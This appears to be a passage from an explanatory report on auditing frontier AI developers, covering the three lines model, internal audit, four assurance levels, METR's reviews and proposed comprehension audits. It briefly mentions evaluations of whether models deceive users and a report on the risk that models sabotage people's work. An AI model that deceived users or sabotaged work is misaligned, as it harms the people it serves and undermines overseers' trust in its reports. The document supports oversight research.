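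One of the experts thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well. Its grades depend on what a system is for, so, like the professions' older methods, it is hard to apply to an all-purpose office assistant. Another expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better.

Governments can change that by requiring assurance, as New York did, or by trying to make it better and more attractive. The UK has so far preferred the second approach. In September 2025 its government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, with plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who provide it, and for an £11 million innovation fund. Evidence from other fields supports training auditors, but it also suggests that well-trained auditors will be more lenient if the company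 they audit can replace them the next year.

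## What assurance of frontier AI developers took from these ideas

An auditor of hiring software can start from what the software is for. Auditors can't do this with the models of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, because customers will use those models for thousands of tasks. From 2022 onwards, people worried about catastrophic harm from AI, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, proposed auditing the developer as well as the model. Developers decide what to test, how to protect their systems and when to release them, and several have published promises about these decisions. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without knowing everything its model can do.

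### Three lines in an AI company

Schuett's 2022 paper showed how an AI company could adopt the three lines model. He was mainly interested in harm to individuals and society, and less in lawsuits or bad publicity.

Suppose a developer has promised to delay the release of any new model that is good at hacking until its safeguards are good enough. In Schuett's version, the first line is the research lead in charge of the model, who tests it, adds safeguards and is responsible for the outcome. Responsibility rises through managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer, and Schuett advises against sharing it between two executives. The second line is mainly the risk and legal teams, who help the research lead write procedures and also challenge the results. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two lines did their jobs and reports to the board.

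In 2022 the big technology companies already had risk teams and internal auditors, but these dealt mostly with business risks. The smaller research labs usually had neither. Schuett recommended that the big companies add AI to their existing teams' work, because a separate AI risk team could blur responsibility. He thought companies should probably not use their safety and ethics researchers as the second line of defense, since these researchers rarely saw risk management as their job.

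He expected the model to uncover risks that nobody was managing, expose procedures that work only on paper, and give the board information that executives had not filtered. He acknowledged that these were arguments from plausibility. One of the few studies of internal audit he could cite, a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but passing an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

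### An audit team that answers to the board

Schuett (2023) looked more closely at the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He described five problems that frontier developers face. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm. Models can spread quickly through copying or theft. Their risks are hard to estimate because many have no precedent. Developers also did not seem to follow established practice in governing risk, such as having a chief risk officer. Internal auditors can probably do most about the last two.

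Suppose the developer planned 20 tests of its model's hacking skills, ran 16 of them before the release date, and reported that the model had passed every test it took. The report is true, but only someone who compares it with the plan will notice the four missing tests. Schuett gives several other reasons to doubt such results. Behaviour in a laboratory may not predict behaviour in use. Most tests record what a model does without explaining why. The people who run the tests often built the model themselves and want to release it.

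An internal auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and check whether the company followed its own safety policy. The policy check matters because delaying a release is expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. The auditor still depends on others to run good tests, but a process audit makes those tests more trustworthy without replacing them with paperwork.

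Schuett also thought that internal audit would help directors, who work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Some of them then had to resign. Schuett used the case to show how much can depend on what directors know, though he did not claim that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome.

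Employees could also take complaints to the internal auditors. An engineer who believed a release was dangerous, but feared being fired for saying so, could go to them, and they could tell the board without making sensitive information public.

The main drawbacks of internal audit are delay, pressure from management and a shortage of qualified people. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can benefit the company too, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That argument works when a rushed release would lose the company money, but it is weaker for harm to people outside the company, which affects the share price only if it becomes public.

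Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, whatever the formal reporting lines. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

### Scope, staff and access

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked through the practical choices. They distinguish three subjects for an audit:

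- **The model:** what it can do, and whether its safeguards block harmful outputs. These findings become outdated fastest and need the scarcest expertise.
- **The systems around it:** access to unreleased models, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents. IT auditors' existing methods, including ISACA's COBIT framework, transfer well to this work.
- **Governance:** who decides on a release, with what information, and who can overrule them. This is the cheapest audit, and its findings last longest.

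A governance audit alone can be badly misleading. In 2017 the American credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known flaws in its software that it had not fixed.

A developer could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know how the company works and keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may see them as checking their own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive evidence can then stay with the internal team.

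In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They recommend reviewing governance annually and fast-changing risks more often, with automated checks of some controls. After an unexpected event, auditors could complete a focused review in six to eight weeks and give limited assurance, the weaker of the two levels accountants use.

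The strength of any conclusion depends on what the auditors may see. With only policies and written procedures, they can judge whether a control looks well designed. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow it, and technical evidence, such as logs and test results, to assess the model and its systems. A company may have good security reasons to refuse this access, but its auditors should then offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

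### What the rules require

Schuett noted that the EU AI Act has no rules on internal audit, but thought that the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out the Act's requirements for developers, might add some. According to Gomez and colleagues, a developer that signs the code must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks from the most capable models. The developer must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. This is essentially the third line's job, but the developer may choose who does it and need not set up an internal audit team.

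Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that complies with it is presumed to comply with the Act. The code requires outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of developers, estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so a developer might reasonably say that it could not find qualified assessors.

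They also compared the risks that different rules cover. The EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and information security. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, fully cover only information security and partly cover the other two. The EU code also partly covers harms that develop through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence, but neither state law covers them. An auditor working only from the state laws would have no standard for judging a chatbot that made users dependent on it.

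### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, who had also led the 2018 report on malicious use, and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with laws, industry practice and the companies' own policies. Their list of risks starts with deliberate misuse by criminals and others, which the professions' AI guidance had mostly left out. It includes harm to third parties, whether or not the developer loses anything.

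Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company by one of its products, which they call an abstraction error. Suppose a developer's public chatbot reliably refuses to help criminals, while its employees use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer restrictions. An accurate audit of the chatbot could reveal little about the company's greatest risk. They recommend examining all of a developer's models, its computing hardware and its decision-making together.

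Their four AI assurance levels, or AALs, indicate how much an audit can establish. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access and evidence | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
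| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems, logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments, repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
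| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of deception |

The scheme borrows from accountancy but does not match it exactly. An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants giving limited assurance word their conclusions in the same negative way. But AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such brief engagements would not count as audits under some other professions' standards. Readers of a report that gives "limited assurance" therefore need to know which scale the auditor used.

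Accountants also distinguish error from fraud, because a method that finds honest mistakes may not find lies. AAL-1 and AAL-2 mostly assume that the company is honest, and the two higher levels progressively drop this assumption. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control, where each country has to verify that a rival it does not trust is complying.

They recommended AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. They also wanted an audit's conclusions to expire when the company materially changed the system. A developer that released a new model every 110 days and paid for an AAL-1 audit of each would spend $1 million to $2 million a year. An AAL-2 audit would cost about the same and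 reveal more about the company as a whole.

Audits of this kind could help the professions with a problem they could not solve themselves. For example, an actuary who has to sign a report based on a supplier's secret model could rely partly on an audit of the supplier. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

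### Testers and reviewers

Most outside checks on developers so far have been tests of models. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to deceive its users. They often have days or weeks, and most can only send the model questions and read its answers. A test produces direct evidence about the model, which a document review cannot. But the testers may never learn about an unreleased model, or whether the company followed its policy when it released the one they tested.

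The line between testing and auditing is not sharp. METR describes itself as a research organisation, but Schuett counted it as an auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned it to evaluate their models. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review its pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version, written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions. This allowed METR to say where the evidence was strong and whether the redactions were reasonable, but it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first AAL-1 audits.

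METR has also reviewed a company's tests without running any itself. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss model, METR examined how the company had checked whether someone could retrain the model to make it dangerous, and made recommendations. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked only from documents, so its conclusions covered the method and not the model.

A reviewer that relies mainly on a company's answers may miss a high risk, and its agreement with the company is much weaker evidence if it would often do so. Suppose a company claims that its models pose a low risk, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. When the risk is low, the reviewer correctly reports this 95% of the time. If the reviewer also reports low risk in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a favourable report raises the reader's estimate that the claim is true only from 50% to 61%. If the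 reviewer makes that mistake in 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate rises to 90%.

An accountant with inadequate evidence could not issue a clean conclusion. METR instead gave its best guess, the reason for it, and its doubts about the evidence. This is more informative for a board or regulator than a refusal to conclude, although a company could quote only the favourable part. Because METR's agreement rested mainly on what the models could not do, it becomes less reliable as Anthropic trains more capable models.

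### What banks' experience shows

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is an obvious objection to copying banks' arrangements, because banks already had risk managers and internal auditors. In 1999 the Basel Committee had suggested an approach similar to the three lines model, and Schuett accepts that widespread failures of risk management helped cause the crisis. He treats the model's failure to prevent past scandals and crises as weak evidence against it.

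The financial crisis was an imperfect test of the three lines model, since supervisors mostly began recommending it afterwards and many risk managers had not heard of it before. But the weaknesses that critics found in banks could easily recur in AI companies. At banks, internal auditors sometimes intervened too late or sided with management. A developer that gives bonuses for launching models on time would also reward its first line for taking risks, as banks did, even if its formal structure was sound.

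Schuett replies that much depends on how a company implements the model. This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. Companies should therefore expect the three lines to clarify who is responsible, and look for separate evidence that those people are doing the job.

### Arthur Andersen's fees

Outside auditors are instead vulnerable to conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accountancy firms, audited the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing about $52 million if it upset its client, and it audited arrangements its own consultants had helped design.

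After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for frontier AI, a strict separation of auditing from consulting, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also note that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, so they say AI auditors should state clearly whether an audit tried to detect deception.

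Some of accountancy's safeguards will be hard to copy because there are few frontier developers. Professional rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of seven large developers, so a specialist firm would have to audit all seven. Alternatively, it could take on other work, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

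Developers also control the access that testers need for their next study, which can put pressure on testers even when developers don't pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits, but do not yet recommend any one of these. The trial in which a common fund paid environmental auditors is a good reason to try a similar arrangement for AI audits.

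An internal audit team does not need to win the next contract, as an outside firm does, but its members still work for the company. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on their behalf, and Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the parts. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared the consequences of raising safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. For this reason, developers need outside auditors as well as internal ones.

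### Safe by what standard?

Even an independent auditor needs criteria to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both accepted and sufficiently detailed. Organisations differ over what counts as a dangerous capability, and often do not write down what result would make a model fail.

Suppose the developer that promised to hold back any model with a skilled hacker's abilities defines this as a model that gives beginners "substantial" help. It gives 200 beginners a hacking exercise. Of the 100 who use the model, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who work without it. The developer could describe this as a rise of ten percentage points and release the model, while a critic could describe it as a 50% increase and object. Two competent auditors with the same data could disagree about whether the help was substantial, as they would if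 asked whether a payroll was fair.

A developer can avoid this by setting a threshold before the test. But if it sets the threshold itself, it can pick one that its model will meet. Auditing against a company's own policy therefore rewards vague or modest promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and industry practice as well. Until more detailed standards exist, an auditor can still usefully check whether the developer set its threshold in advance and reported every test.

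### Asking people to explain their work

Independence and criteria are not enough if nobody at the company understands what it has built. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) argues that the volume of this work could overwhelm human reviewers well before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, which does not address how well staff understand their work.

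In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They first read the code, results and records. Then, for up to about 90 minutes, they question the people responsible in a meeting like an oral thesis exam. Those questioned may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. The auditors give them little notice, to learn what they understood when they approved the work.

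At least one participant must be able to answer adequately on each important subject. Nobody has to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field knows. If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the group has corrected the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its authority to release anything. Participants can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. A poor result must not affect anyone's performance review.

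Comprehension auditing goes well beyond the IIA's 2018 advice to interview the people responsible for a black-box system. The auditors would be experts who had already studied the work, so they could better judge whether an explanation was true, and their findings would have immediate consequences. The idea also resembles the actuaries' principle that professionals should understand a model before relying on it, except that someone else would judge whether they do.

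Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of pieces of work would fail, a random sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need a sample of 90 for the same chance. But a single failure is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Even at the 5% rate, a sample of 17 has a 58% chance of including at least one, so the company would need more audits to tell a rare lapse from a widespread one.

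A team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it is safe, so comprehension audits would supplement tests of the model. They need auditors as qualified as the researchers they question. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They propose barring shareholders from leading an audit but letting them assist if they disclose their holdings.
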